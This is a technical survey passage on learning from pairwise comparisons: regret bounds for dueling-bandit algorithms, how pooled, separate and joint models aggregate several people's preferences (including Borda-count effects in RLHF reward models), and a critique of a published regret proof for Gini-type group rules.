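Kayal and colleagues conclude that a learner needs the same order of samples to find a nearly optimal option whether it receives comparisons or numerical reports. The rates in the last column match the best known rates for numerical feedback. Comparisons also can't do much better than numerical reports, because a learner can produce one Bradley–Terry answer by checking which of two reports is larger, provided their noise follows a Gumbel distribution. They call this argument informal because the lower bound they cite for numerical feedback assumes normal noise.

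"Of the same order" leaves out the constants. Their size can be seen through Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation determines an unknown quantity. Two reports with Gumbel noise carry information $\frac12$ about the difference $d$ between two utilities. One comparison carries $\sigma'(d)$, which is $\frac14$ if the utilities are equal, so the learner needs two comparisons to match each pair of reports. It needs 11 if the difference is 3, the most that $B=1.5$ allows, and about 11,000 if the difference is 10, the most that $B=5$ allows, because an agent who nearly always gives the same answer reveals almost nothing about the strength of the preference.

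The constant $\kappa=1/\sigma'(2B)$ is the worst case of this effect, about 22 for $B=1.5$ and about 22,000 for $B=5$. The table shows how $\kappa$ enters the leading term of each regret bound, ignoring its smaller effect on the information gain. Kayal and colleagues note that the published POP-BO bound is stated without its dependence on $\kappa$. The table's entry for POP-BO comes from following the constants through its proof, with the inverted term corrected.

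| Bound | Factor | $B=1.5$ | $B=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB, as published | $\kappa^2$ | 490 | 485 million |
| POP-BO, published threshold | $\kappa^{3/2}$ | 104 | 3.3 million |
| MaxMinLCB, without the conversion to utilities | $\kappa$ | 22 | 22,000 |
| POP-BO, averaged threshold | $\sqrt\kappa$ | 4.7 | 148 |
| MR-LPF | None | 1 | 1 |

Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the posterior and acts as if it were true, doesn't automatically avoid the factor $\kappa$. According to *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, a 2024 version of the algorithm by Li and colleagues for linear utilities in $d$ dimensions has regret of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$.

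It seems wrong that $\kappa$ should multiply the whole bound. If Ana nearly always prefers one temperature to another, the learner can't tell how strong her preference is, but it needs only a handful of answers to discard the worse temperature.

MR-LPF uses this by eliminating options. If the first round is long enough, every remaining pair has an answer probability between ¼ and ¾, and from then on the learner can replace $\kappa$ with 6. This removes $\kappa$ from the bound, but the theorem applies only if $T$ is at least some $T_0$ that guarantees a long enough first round, and $T_0$ grows roughly like $\kappa^4$. For the thermostat with 81 settings, $B=2$, $\kappa=19$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\lambda=0.25$, $T_0$ is more than a trillion queries.

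### Keeping the constant out of the leading term

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* removes this condition and allows general classes of utility functions, not just those of a kernel. Its algorithm, GINOP, also uses a likelihood-based confidence set. Let $\hat f$ be the best-fitting function, and let $\omega(x,x')$ be the largest disagreement between two functions in the set about the utility difference of $x$ and $x'$. The learner chooses both options in one step:

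$$(x_t,x'_t)=\arg\max_{x,x'}\ \hat f(x)+\hat f(x')+\omega(x,x').$$

Both options should look good, and the learner should be unsure which is better. It gets no bonus for comparing an option with itself, since $\omega(x,x)=0$.

This rule bounds the average regret of the pair by $\omega(x_t,x'_t)$. The chosen pair scores at least as high as the pair $(x^*,x_t)$, so

$$\hat f(x^*)-\hat f(x'_t)\le\omega(x_t,x'_t)-\omega(x^*,x_t).$$

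It also scores at least as high as $(x^*,x'_t)$, which gives the same inequality with $x_t$ and $x'_t$ exchanged. Replacing $\hat f$ with $u$ in the two inequalities adds at most $\omega(x^*,x'_t)+\omega(x^*,x_t)$, which cancels the subtracted terms. The two losses therefore sum to at most $2\omega(x_t,x'_t)$.

The next step limits where $\kappa$ enters the bound. An answer is uninformative only if the two utilities are far apart, and then at least one option must be far below the best. Such questions add to the regret, so a learner with little regret can't have asked many of them. In the proof this leads to an inequality of the form $R_T\le a+b\sqrt{R_T}$, which implies that $R_T$ is at most of order $a+b^2$. The term $a$ grows with $\sqrt T$ but depends on the logistic function only through its slope at zero, which is ¼. The constant $\kappa$ appears only in $b^2$.

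For linear utilities, the regret bound is of order $d\sqrt T+\kappa d^3$, up to logarithms. The first term matches a known lower bound, so in this case comparisons are as good as numerical feedback once $T$ is large enough. If $d=10$ and we ignore the other constants and logarithms, the second term is larger until about 5 million queries for $B=1.5$ and about 5 trillion for $B=5$.

The improvement is less complete for kernels. With a squared-exponential kernel, GINOP's leading term is of order $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. This term no longer contains $\kappa$, but it keeps the extra factor $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ that MR-LPF avoids.

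The theorem may not give a useful bound for Matérn kernels, because it combines a tolerance of $1/T^2$ with an information gain whose $\lambda$ is proportional to that tolerance. For $\nu=5/2$ in one dimension, this makes the information gain grow like $T^{1/2}$ instead of $T^{1/6}$. The term with $\kappa$ contains the square of the information gain and the log covering number, so it grows faster than $T$. A larger tolerance might fix this, but the general claim that comparisons are as efficient as numerical feedback is better supported for linear utilities than for rough kernels.

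### Recommending one option

If the colleagues only want a good final setting for Ana, the learner has to choose one option at the end. Each answer shows which option won that question, but beating a bad option is little evidence that the winner is good.

Xu and colleagues recommend the option $x_t$ from the round with the smallest upper bound on the loss, $2w_{t-1}s_{t-1}(x_t,x'_t)$, which the learner can compute without knowing $u$. The smallest bound is at most the average, so the recommended option's loss is at most the regret bound divided by $T$. For the linear and squared-exponential kernels, this bound shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ with the published threshold and $T^{-1/2}$ with the averaged one, up to logarithmic factors.

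A weaker form of the same idea works for any algorithm with a regret bound. If the learner picks one of its past options at random, the expected loss is the average regret per round. But this guarantee holds only on average over the random pick, so the option Ana gets could be worse than average.

MR-LPF can recommend any option that survives to the end. The longest of the $R$ rounds contains at least $1/R$ of the queries, and every survivor has passed it. The recommended option's excess probability of losing to the best option is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{\gamma_T/T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes about 4 times as many queries with a squared-exponential kernel and 5.3 times as many with a one-dimensional Matérn kernel with $\nu=5/2$. Halving the corresponding bound for POP-BO, with its published threshold and a squared-exponential kernel, takes about 16 times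 as many.

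## Pooled, separate and joint models of several agents

When several agents answer queries, the learner must decide whose answers to use in estimating each agent's utility function. A pooled model fits one function to everybody's answers, while separate models fit a function to each agent's own answers. A joint model fits a function for each agent but estimates them all together, so that Ana's answers also shift the estimate of Ben's utility.

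### One function for everybody

A pooled model needs the fewest answers, and the learner doesn't have to record who gave them. Suppose there are two options and three agents. Agent 1's utility for $x$ is 4 higher than for $y$, while agents 2 and 3 each prefer $y$ by 1.2. The average difference is $(4-1.2-1.2)/3=0.53$, so the average rule chooses $x$. But if the learner asks an agent picked at random, the probability that the answer is "$x$" is

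$$\tfrac13\big[\sigma(4)+2\sigma(-1.2)\big]=\tfrac13(0.982+2\times0.231)=0.482 .$$

The single function that best fits these answers ranks $y$ first, with a utility 0.07 higher than that of $x$. More answers only make the learner more confident in this ranking.

All three agents follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The trouble comes from averaging their probabilities, because the logistic function flattens out for large utility differences. Agent 1's utility difference is 3.3 times as large as either of the others, but it moves the answer probability only 1.8 times as far from one half. Even if agent 1 always answered "$x$", the average probability of that answer would be only 0.488.

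Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model, such as the identity of the person answering. They prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their *Borda count*,

$$\mathrm{BC}(x)=\frac1{|X|}\sum_{x'\in X}p(x,x'),$$

where $p(x,x')$ is the probability that a randomly chosen agent prefers $x$ to $x'$, and $p(x,x)=\frac12$. The name comes from a voting rule that scores candidates in the same way. The theorem assumes finitely many options, unlimited answers about pairs drawn uniformly at random, no restriction on the shape of the fitted function, and a penalty on its squared values.

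The proof is short. At the best fit $\hat u$ the derivative of the penalised loss is zero, which means that for every option $x$

$$\sum_{x'}\sigma\big(\hat u(x)-\hat u(x')\big)+c\,\hat u(x)=\sum_{x'}p(x,x'),$$

with $c>0$ from the penalty. The left side is the same increasing function of $\hat u(x)$ for every option, so an option with a higher Borda count has a higher fitted utility.

Borda counts depend on which other options are on the list. If we add a third option $z$ to the example, and every agent rates it halfway between $x$ and $y$, the agents' answers about $x$ and $y$ don't change. But the Borda counts are now 0.504 for $x$, 0.500 for $z$ and 0.496 for $y$, so the pooled fit puts $x$ first. The comparisons with $z$ involve differences half as large, which fall on a steeper part of the logistic function. In those comparisons, agent 1's preference counts 2.6 times as much as each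 of the others', rather than the 1.8 times between $x$ and $y$.

If the learner asks about some pairs more often than others, each term in the sums above gets a weight equal to the number of times it asked about that pair. When a learner picks its own questions, its choices therefore also determine, as a side effect, how the agents' preferences are weighted.

Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled fit ranks options by average utility if the agents' deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across options, apart from some unusual distributions. Smooth utility functions can't meet this condition exactly, since a colleague who likes 20 °C more than the others do will usually like 20.5 °C more too. In the thermostat example, the Borda count still peaks within 0.1 °C of the average rule's choice of 21.6 °C, because no colleague's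 utilities differ by more than 2 and the logistic function is fairly straight over that range.

When preferences are stronger, a better algorithm doesn't help if the answers are anonymous. Three agents who all prefer $y$ by 0.07 would produce the same distribution of answers as the three agents above, yet their average utility difference has the opposite sign. Similarly, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when agents answer without noise, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context. Recording who answers solves the problem in the example, because repeated questions show that one agent says "$x$" 98% of the time and the other two each say it 23% of the time.

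Pooling also undermines the confidence sets. Suppose three agents have utilities $(4,2,0)$, $(0,4,2)$ and $(2,0,4)$ for $x$, $y$ and $z$. Their pooled answers favour $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$, each 59% of the time. No utility function can produce this cycle, so there is no true function for the confidence set to contain.

### Pooled preferences in language models

Chatbot developers fit pooled models on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses. The developer fits one utility function (the "reward model") to all the comparisons, then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly under it.

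Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions assistant, most of whose users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of utility when the assistant mentions the grant and the rest gain ten. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2, but a pooled fit gives higher scores to responses that leave it out.

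They tested the theorem on artificial data in which each option is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 have utility $a$ for everyone, and options from 0.8 upwards have utility $2a$ or 0 with equal probability. The average utility is $a$ for every option, so the best option is 1. However, the Borda count is about 0.90 just below 0.8 and only 0.55 at 1. The fitted utilities closely followed the Borda count.

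Their remedy, distributional preference learning, fits a distribution of utilities to each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that something hidden affects the answers. They tried it on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture without being told which criterion each rater used.

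They then checked how often each model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to provoke harmful responses.

| Model | Trained on | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
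| Same, scored by its lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Fitting a distribution alone made the first figure worse. The improvement came from scoring each response by the lower end of its distribution, which resembles the minimum rule. The method treats the utilities of two responses as independent draws, although the same person judges both, so it doesn't model individual raters.

The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, so the split is cleaner than we would expect among people with different values. The raters might also differ in skill. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) models raters of varying competence who help to learn a single objective, and reports lower regret from doing so. That model is right if a careless rater and a careful one want the same thing, but it doesn't help with Ana and Chloe, who are both competent and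 want different temperatures.

### One confidence set per agent

Separate models avoid the aggregation problem by leaving the aggregation to an explicit rule. The learner builds a confidence set $C^i_t$ for each agent from that agent's own answers, at level $\delta/n$ instead of $\delta$. The probability that at least one set ever misses its true function is then

$$P\big(\exists\,i,t:\ u_i\notin C^i_t\big)\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\delta}{n}=\delta .$$

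The union bound doesn't require answers to be independent across agents. But each agent's answers must still follow the Bradley–Terry model given everything that happened before, which can fail when agents hear one another's votes, as discussed below.

Replacing $\delta$ by $\delta/n$ adds $\ln n$ to the threshold obtained earlier by averaging over functions. With $B=1.5$, $\delta=0.05$ and 30 answers from each agent, the threshold rises from at most 10.2 for one agent to 11.3 for each of three and 14.8 for each of 100. Interval widths grow with the square root of the threshold, so going from one agent to 100 widens each interval by at most about 20%. The learner needed 90 answers to conclude that Ana prefers 20 °C to 22 °C, but it needs about 110 if she is one of three colleagues and about 160 if she is one of 100.

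So $\ln n$ adds little. Having every agent answer enough questions to determine a whole function adds more, because it multiplies the total number of answers by $n$.

If the group uses the average rule, even the $\ln n$ is avoidable. Let the agents answer one after another, and suppose each answer has its Bradley–Terry probability given all the earlier ones. The product of the agents' likelihood ratios is then itself a martingale, and one application of Ville's inequality covers everyone:

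$$\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{\|g\|\le B}\ell^i_t(g)-\ell^i_t(u_i)\Big]\ \le\ \ln\frac1\delta+\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\frac{B^2}{2}+\frac12\ln\det\!\Big(I+\tfrac14K^{D,i}_t\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell^i_t$ is the log-likelihood of agent $i$'s answers, and $K^{D,i}_t$ is the dueling-kernel matrix of the questions asked of agent $i$. For 100 agents with 30 answers each, the right-hand side is at most 725, whereas the separate thresholds add up to 1,483. The inequality bounds the total misfit, and the error in the average utility depends on that total. It gives little protection to any one agent, since nearly all of the misfit could fall on Chloe. A group that cares about its worst-off member should keep the separate sets.

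### A kernel for options and agents

Neither approach uses the fact that people's tastes are often related. A joint model treats the pair (option, agent) as a single input and gives it the kernel

$$K\big((x,i),(x',j)\big)=k(x,x')\,C_{ij}.$$

The symmetric matrix $C$ describes how similar the agents are and, like a kernel, must have no negative eigenvalues. If $C$ is the identity, the agents are unrelated and the model splits into a separate model for each agent. If every entry is 1, all agents share one function, which gives the pooled model. For comparisons, the dueling kernel replaces $k$.

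Take Ana and Ben, with

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The value 0.6 is realistic for Ana and Ben, because the cosine of the angle between their true utility functions in the RKHS is 0.61. The cosine is 0.32 for Ben and Chloe and 0.04 for Ana and Chloe. Under the learner's prior, Ana's and Ben's utility differences between 20 and 22 °C are each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.89, and the two differences have correlation 0.6.

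Ana now says that she prefers 20 °C. As calculated earlier, her own difference then has mean 0.34 and standard deviation 0.82. Ben's difference equals 0.6 times hers plus an independent remainder with variance $0.787\,(1-0.6^2)=0.504$. His mean therefore moves to $0.6\times0.34=0.20$, and his variance becomes

$$0.504+0.6^2\times0.82^2=0.746,$$

a standard deviation of 0.86. Ben hasn't said anything, and the learner's interval for him is already 3% narrower. If Ana answers the same question often enough to remove all doubt about her, Ben's standard deviation falls to 0.71 but no further, because of the part of his taste that is unrelated to hers. The mean moves towards Ana's preference too, which in this case is the wrong direction: Ben actually prefers 22 °C.

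These are Bayesian intervals. A frequentist guarantee needs a norm bound for the joint function $f(x,i)=u_i(x)$, and that norm depends on $C$. For two agents with off-diagonal entry $c$,

$$\|f\|^2=\frac{\|u_1\|^2+\|u_2\|^2-2c\,\langle u_1,u_2\rangle}{1-c^2}.$$

For Ana and Ben, this is 8 at $c=0$, falls to 7.2 at $c=0.34$, returns to 8 at $c=0.61$, and reaches 19 at $c=0.9$. Compared with no sharing, moderate sharing makes the true pair of functions look simpler, but sharing beyond $c=0.61$ makes it look more complicated.

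Given a joint norm bound $B_C$, the averaged threshold for comparisons still applies if $B_C$ replaces $B$ and the kernel matrix in the log-determinant accounts for the agents. Each entry of that matrix is the dueling kernel of two questions times $C_{ij}$, where agent $i$ answered the first question and agent $j$ answered the second.

### Few shared tastes, less to learn

The savings from a joint model depend mainly on the rank of $C$. Suppose each of 100 colleagues has a utility function that is a weighted average of two shared functions, one favoring cool temperatures and the other warm ones. If colleague $i$ puts weight $a_i$ on the first, then $C_{ij}=a_ia_j+(1-a_i)(1-a_j)$, which has rank 2 however many colleagues there are.

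For a matrix of rank $d$, Krause and Ong, in *Contextual Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2011), bound the information gain of the joint kernel by

$$\gamma_T(k\cdot C)\ \le\ d\,\gamma_T(k)+d\log T .$$

With unrelated agents, the same bound has $n$ in place of $d$. The $d\log T$ term isn't needed when the diagonal entries of $C$ are at most 1. To prove this, we can write $C$ as a sum of $d$ rank-one matrices, so that the joint kernel matrix is a sum of $d$ copies of the ordinary kernel matrix, each with its rows and columns scaled by factors of absolute value at most 1. The scaling can't increase $\ln\det(I+\lambda^{-1}K)$, and the log-determinant for a sum is at most the sum of the log-determinants, since $\det(I+P+Q)\le\det(I+P)\det(I+Q)$ for positive semidefinite matrices, so $\gamma_T(k\cdot C)\le d\,\gamma_T(k)$.

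*Exploiting Concavity Information in Gaussian Process Contextual Bandit Optimization* (2025) applies Krause and Ong's bounds to a kernel in which each shared function has its own kernel. This might suit a group in which, for example, the liking for warmth varies more smoothly with temperature than the liking for cold.

In the office of 100, suppose the two shared functions have norm at most 1.5 and each colleague has answered 30 questions. The joint norm satisfies $B_C^2\le 2\times1.5^2=4.5$, compared with $100\times1.5^2=225$ for unrelated colleagues. The log-determinant term is at most twice what 3,000 answers could reveal about one function, which for the thermostat kernel is at most 31. The threshold is therefore at most 67, down from 725. It falls because the learner has to find two functions instead of 100.

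A matrix of full rank saves much less. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2020), in *No-regret Algorithms for Multi-task Bayesian Optimization*, study the case in which every agent reports on the same option in every round, and bound the information gain in terms of the eigenvalues $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$ of $C$:

$$\gamma(k\cdot C,\lambda)\ \le\ \sum_{i:\,\xi_i>0}\gamma_T(k,\lambda/\xi_i).$$

Each eigenvalue $\xi_i$ acts like one agent with noise variance $\lambda/\xi_i$. For Ana and Ben the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. In every direction of function space that the learner has explored thoroughly, the correlation reduces the information gain by $\frac12\ln\frac1{1.6\times0.4}=0.22$ units, while the total keeps growing with the number of answers. So the correlation of 0.6 helps the learner early on but doesn't change the growth rate of the information gain.

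### When the matrix is wrong

All of this assumes that the learner has a reasonable $C$. Suppose it treats Ana and Chloe as very alike and sets their entry to 0.9. It asks Ana about 20 and 22 °C until her difference, 0.787, is practically certain. The joint model then predicts a difference of 0.71 for Chloe with a standard deviation of 0.39, so the interval within two standard deviations of the prediction runs from −0.07 to 1.48. Chloe's true difference is −0.56, more than three standard deviations below the prediction.

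Asking Ana more questions doesn't correct this error. Chloe would have to answer about 35 times before the estimate for her reached zero, and more before it clearly had the right sign. With $C_{ij}=0$, the estimate would have started at zero.

In the frequentist version, the same mistake appears in the norm. At $c=0.9$, the joint function of Ana and Chloe has squared norm 40 instead of 8. Using 40 as the bound preserves the learner's guarantee but widens its confidence intervals, while keeping the bound at 8 excludes the true pair of functions before the first query.

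Low rank is the most useful assumption but also the riskiest. If Chloe's utility function isn't a combination of the two shared functions, the model can't represent it, and the error remains even after thousands of her own answers. With a full-rank $C$, her answers eventually outweigh what the model infers from other agents. The joint model's estimates are most likely to be wrong for an agent with unusual tastes who has answered few questions, because the model fills the gaps with other agents' preferences. The pooled model has a more severe form of this problem, and it affects every agent.

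Sessa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning with No Regret*, work out when sharing improves the guarantee for numerical feedback. They measure how much the agents differ by

$$\epsilon=\max_i\frac{\|u_i-u_{\mathrm{avg}}\|}{B},$$

where $u_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the average of the agents' functions, and they use a task kernel with a single parameter $b$. At $b=0$ the agents are unrelated, and as $b$ grows the model approaches a pooled one. Once there are at least as many rounds as agents, their theorem uses sharing only if $\epsilon\le n^{-1/4}T^{-1/2}$. For three colleagues and 100 rounds that means $\epsilon\le0.076$. With $B=2$, the thermostat group has $\epsilon=0.80$, so the theorem sets $b=0$ and treats Ana, Ben and Chloe separately.

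The condition tightens as $T$ grows, because an agent with many answers of its own needs other agents' answers less. Part of this strictness probably comes from the proof, since joint learning clearly beat both separate and pooled learning in the paper's simulations with five related tasks, even though the tasks were too dissimilar to meet the condition. However, the simulations used the best of several values tried for $b$, which biases the comparison in favor of the joint model.

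Krause and Ong had found the same ordering on a vaccine-design problem, where the agents were immune-system molecules and the options were peptides that might bind to them. The joint model did better than a separate learner for each molecule and better than merging them all. Both experiments used numerical measurements and let the learner choose a different option for each task. A group with one thermostat has to share a single setting, so the results are better evidence about estimating several functions than about choosing for a group.

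If the learner doesn't know $\epsilon$, Sessa and colleagues suggest starting from the smallest plausible value and moving to the next candidate whenever a test shows that the current one is inconsistent with the reports. If $M$ of the candidate values are too small, the regret bound grows by a factor of order $\sqrt{M+1}$. This procedure protects against misjudging the overall degree of similarity between agents, but it doesn't identify which agents resemble each other.

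### Comparisons or numbers?

The first joint models for preferences learned the similarities from data. *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Guo and Sanner, 2010) put a Gaussian process on the joint space of user features and item features, and fitted its parameters to the preferences of earlier users so that a new user would have to answer fewer questions. Houlsby, Huszar and colleagues (2012) removed the need for user features by learning a small number of shared functions, much as film-recommendation systems do. They also used a "preference kernel" of the same form as the dueling kernel. Both models handle comparisons and rely on approximate Bayesian inference, but neither has a regret bound for a fixed group of people.

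The regret theory for joint models went the other way and began with numerical feedback. Krause and Ong proved bounds for a learner that sees, in each round, which task it faces. Chowdhury and Gopalan let one option serve all the tasks at once, which is closer to a group decision, and bounded the length of the whole vector of errors at an option:

$$\|u(x)-\mu_t(x)\|_2\ \le\ \Big(\|f\|+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac1\delta+\ln\det(I+\lambda^{-1}K_t)}\Big)\sqrt{\Lambda_t(x)} .$$

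Here $R$ is the scale of the noise, $K_t$ is the joint kernel matrix, and $\Lambda_t(x)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the posterior covariance of the agents' utilities at $x$. Combining one interval per agent would replace $\Lambda_t(x)$ with the sum of the agents' variances, which can make the bound $\sqrt n$ times larger. The bound extends to any aggregation rule that changes smoothly with the agents' utilities. For the average rule, the error is at most $1/\sqrt n$ times the length of the vector of the agents' errors.

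In Chowdhury and Gopalan's simulations with functions drawn from a known kernel, the joint model learned faster than separate models, and the gap was larger with 20 tasks than with two. The learner had the correct matrix in these runs, so the results show the best case for the joint model.

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, learn from comparisons, using a kernel on pairs of a context and an option. Their learner compares a promising option with a random one and estimates the probability that the promising option wins. Within one context, this probability, a form of the Borda count, ranks the options in the same order as utility does. They prove that after $T$ comparisons the loss in the worst context is of order $\gamma_T/\sqrt T$, provided that the utility and the winning probability both have bounded norms.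 Their contexts are prompts and similar circumstances. One could let the context be the agent's identity, but the method would then recommend a separate temperature to each colleague.

| Work | Feedback | What links the agents or tasks | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonilla and colleagues | Comparisons | Features of the agents | No regret bound |
| Houlsby and colleagues | Comparisons | A few shared functions | No regret bound |
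| Krause and Ong | Numbers, one task per round | Known kernel | Cumulative regret |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | Numbers, all tasks every round | Known kernel | Cumulative regret |
| Sessa and colleagues | Numbers, one task per round | One parameter, known or not | Cumulative regret |
| Mehta and colleagues | Comparisons | Known kernel | Loss of the final choice |
| Adachi and colleagues | Comparisons | Influence between agents | Cumulative regret |

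The matrix in the last row describes how agents influence one another's answers, not how similar their tastes are. For similar tastes, the joint-kernel threshold given above extends the confidence sets to comparisons, but the learner must know both $C$ and the joint norm bound. The guarantee no longer applies if the learner estimates $C$ from the same answers. Separate sets seem safer for a group as small as the office, where $\ln n$ is only 1.1 and the learner has no independent evidence of whose tastes are similar.

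## Choosing queries for a group and bounding its regret

Three people who share a thermostat share one temperature, so the learner has one regret to keep down rather than three. In each round it loses the difference between the best aggregated utility and the aggregated utility of its choice:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^T\Big(\mathcal A[u(x^*)]-\mathcal A[u(x_t)]\Big).$$

Here $u(x)$ lists the agents' utilities at $x$, $\mathcal A$ is the aggregation rule, and $x^*$ is the option that maximises $\mathcal A[u(x)]$. Adachi et al. use the same definition. Under the average rule, a day at 24 °C adds 0.21 to the regret, because the colleagues' average utility is 1.08 there and 1.29 at the optimum, 21.6 °C. Averaging the three individual regrets instead would add 0.71 a day even at 21.6 °C, because no temperature is everybody's favourite.

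### The bound for the average rule

The learner compares each new option with the previous one, $x'_t=x_{t-1}$, as in the one-agent algorithm, and picks the option with the largest optimistic gain for the group:

$$x_t=\arg\max_{x}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{f_i\in C^i_{t-1}}\big(f_i(x)-f_i(x'_t)\big).$$

With separate confidence sets, the learner can search each agent's set on its own and average the results.

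Build the sets at level $\delta/n$ and suppose that they all contain the true utility functions. Let $f_{t,i}$ be the function that attains agent $i$'s maximum at $x_t$. The optimism step of the one-agent proof then bounds the group's loss in round $t$ by

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\big[f_{t,i}(x_t)-f_{t,i}(x'_t)\big]-\big[u_i(x_t)-u_i(x'_t)\big]\Big).$$

Each term is one agent's error about the pair in question, so a constant added to anybody's utilities cancels. The earlier error bound limits each term to $2w_{t-1}s_{t-1}(x_t,x'_t)$. If everyone answers every query and the agents share a kernel, $s_{t-1}$ is the same for all of them, because it depends on the questions and not on the answers. The average of $n$ equal bounds is the same bound, and the rest of the one-agent proof gives

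$$R_T\le 2w_T\sqrt{C\,T\gamma_T}.$$

With the averaged threshold, this is of order $\gamma_T\sqrt{\kappa T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The number of agents $n$ appears only as $\ln n$ inside $w_T$.

The learner can also use the single inequality that bounds the agents' total misfit. Because the square root is concave, the average of the agents' error bounds is at most the bound for their average misfit, so the learner can replace each agent's threshold with the bound on the total divided by $n$. For 100 agents with 30 answers each, this lowers the threshold per agent from 14.8 to 7.3 and narrows the interval for the average by roughly a quarter. The resulting bound is probably still too loose, since it adds up the agents' errors as if they were all in the same direction.

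The guarantee is weaker when we count answers instead of rounds. $T$ rounds take $nT$ answers, so after $M$ answers the bound on the average loss per round is $2w\sqrt{Cn\gamma/M}$. An office of 100 needs about 33 times as many answers as an office of three to reach the same bound.

### Why the minimum rule breaks the proof

Optimism also bounds the group's loss under the minimum rule: the loss is at most the difference between the learner's optimistic estimate of the group's improvement and the actual improvement. The proof fails at the next step because that difference no longer depends only on the agents' pairwise errors.

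In the earlier two-agent example, the true utilities are $(2,0)$ at $x$ and $(1,0.8)$ at $y$, but the learner may believe they are $(2,2)$ and $(1,2.8)$. Each agent's utility difference between $x$ and $y$ is the same in both versions, so all pairwise errors are zero. Moving from $y$ to $x$ changes the true minimum by $-0.8$, while the learner expects a gain of 1, an error of 1.8. Under the generalised Gini rule with $\rho=0.5$, the true change is $-0.2$ and the estimated change is $+0.4$, an error of 0.6. Because the pairwise errors are zero, no constant multiple of them can bound either of these errors.

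No algorithm can fix this using comparisons alone. If $x$ and $y$ are the only options, the agents' answers have the same distribution in both versions, so the learner behaves the same way in both. If the learner chooses $x$ in a fraction $p$ of the rounds on average, its average loss under the minimum rule is $0.8p$ when the original utilities are true and $1-p$ when the shifted ones are. One of these is at least 0.44 for any $p$, so every such method has expected regret of at least $0.44\,T$ in one of the two cases. For the Gini rule with $\rho=0.5$, the same calculation gives $0.13\,T$. Both versions satisfy a norm bound of 3.5 if the kernel treats the two options as unrelated.

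The optimistic learner performs about this badly. At $y$, its optimistic estimate of the gain from moving to $x$ is 1, and at $x$, its optimistic estimate of the gain from moving back is 0.8, so it alternates between the two forever.

In the thermostat example, the squared-exponential kernel eventually settles the levels, but slowly and only through the artificial convention described earlier. Until then, the group could lose 0.65 a day under the minimum rule because of the nearly constant shift of Ana's utility.

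### What the published proof assumes

Adachi and colleagues state a single regret theorem for the whole Gini family, including rules close to the minimum. Every case in their proof uses a lemma that bounds the group's loss by a constant times the agents' pairwise errors. The two-agent example violates this bound, but the lemma's assumptions exclude that example.

One assumption is that the optimistic estimate is too high for every agent at the new option and too low for every agent at the previous one. The algorithm does not guarantee this, and the assumption fails in the example, where the shifted utilities are too high for agent 2 at both $x$ and $y$. The proof relies heavily on this assumption to bound the level errors. If an agent's estimate is too high by $a>0$ at the new option and too low by $b>0$ at the previous one, the pairwise error is $a+b$, so neither level error can exceed it.

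The argument for this assumption starts from monotonicity, the property that the aggregated utility rises when one agent gains and nobody else loses. It then uses the converse, that a higher aggregated utility makes every agent better off. The converse is false, because the minimum rule ranks utilities $(1,1)$ above $(5,0)$ even though agent 1 is worse off with $(1,1)$.

A further assumption concerns two vectors of level errors, one for each option in the pair. It requires the norm of their sum to be at most a constant times the norm of their difference, and the norm of the difference to stay above a fixed positive number. The statement of the assumption and the proof of the lemma use different signs. With the signs in the proof, the difference is the pairwise error, which then cannot shrink towards zero as the regret bound requires. If the signs in the statement are used instead, the difference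 is some other quantity and the lemma does not follow.

None of this affects the average rule, because its weights are all equal and sorting the agents makes no difference. The regret bound's growth rate in $T$ still holds for that rule, provided the confidence sets allow for $n$ chances of error instead of one. For the other Gini rules, the theorem depends on an assumption that can fail badly.

### Repairing the argument

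Comparisons supply all the information the learner needs except one number per agent. The learner fixes a reference option $x_0$, such as today's temperature. In every round, the learner chooses the option $x$ with the largest optimistic aggregated utility, $\max_f\mathcal A[f(x)]$, and each agent rates $x_0$ on a common scale and compares the new option with $x_0$ rather than with the previous option.

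The Gini weights are non-negative and add up to one, so the aggregated utility never changes by more than the largest change in any one agent's utility. If the ratings determine every $u_i(x_0)$ to within $\eta_t$, the loss in round $t$ is at most

$$2\eta_t+2w_{t-1}\,s_{t-1}(x_t,x_0).$$

If the rating errors are independent, $\eta_t$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ up to a logarithmic factor, so the ratings add a term of order $\sqrt T$ to the regret. The other term sums to the same amount as before. The minimum rule then has the same regret rate as the average rule, without the extra factor of $\sqrt n$ that Adachi and colleagues give for it.

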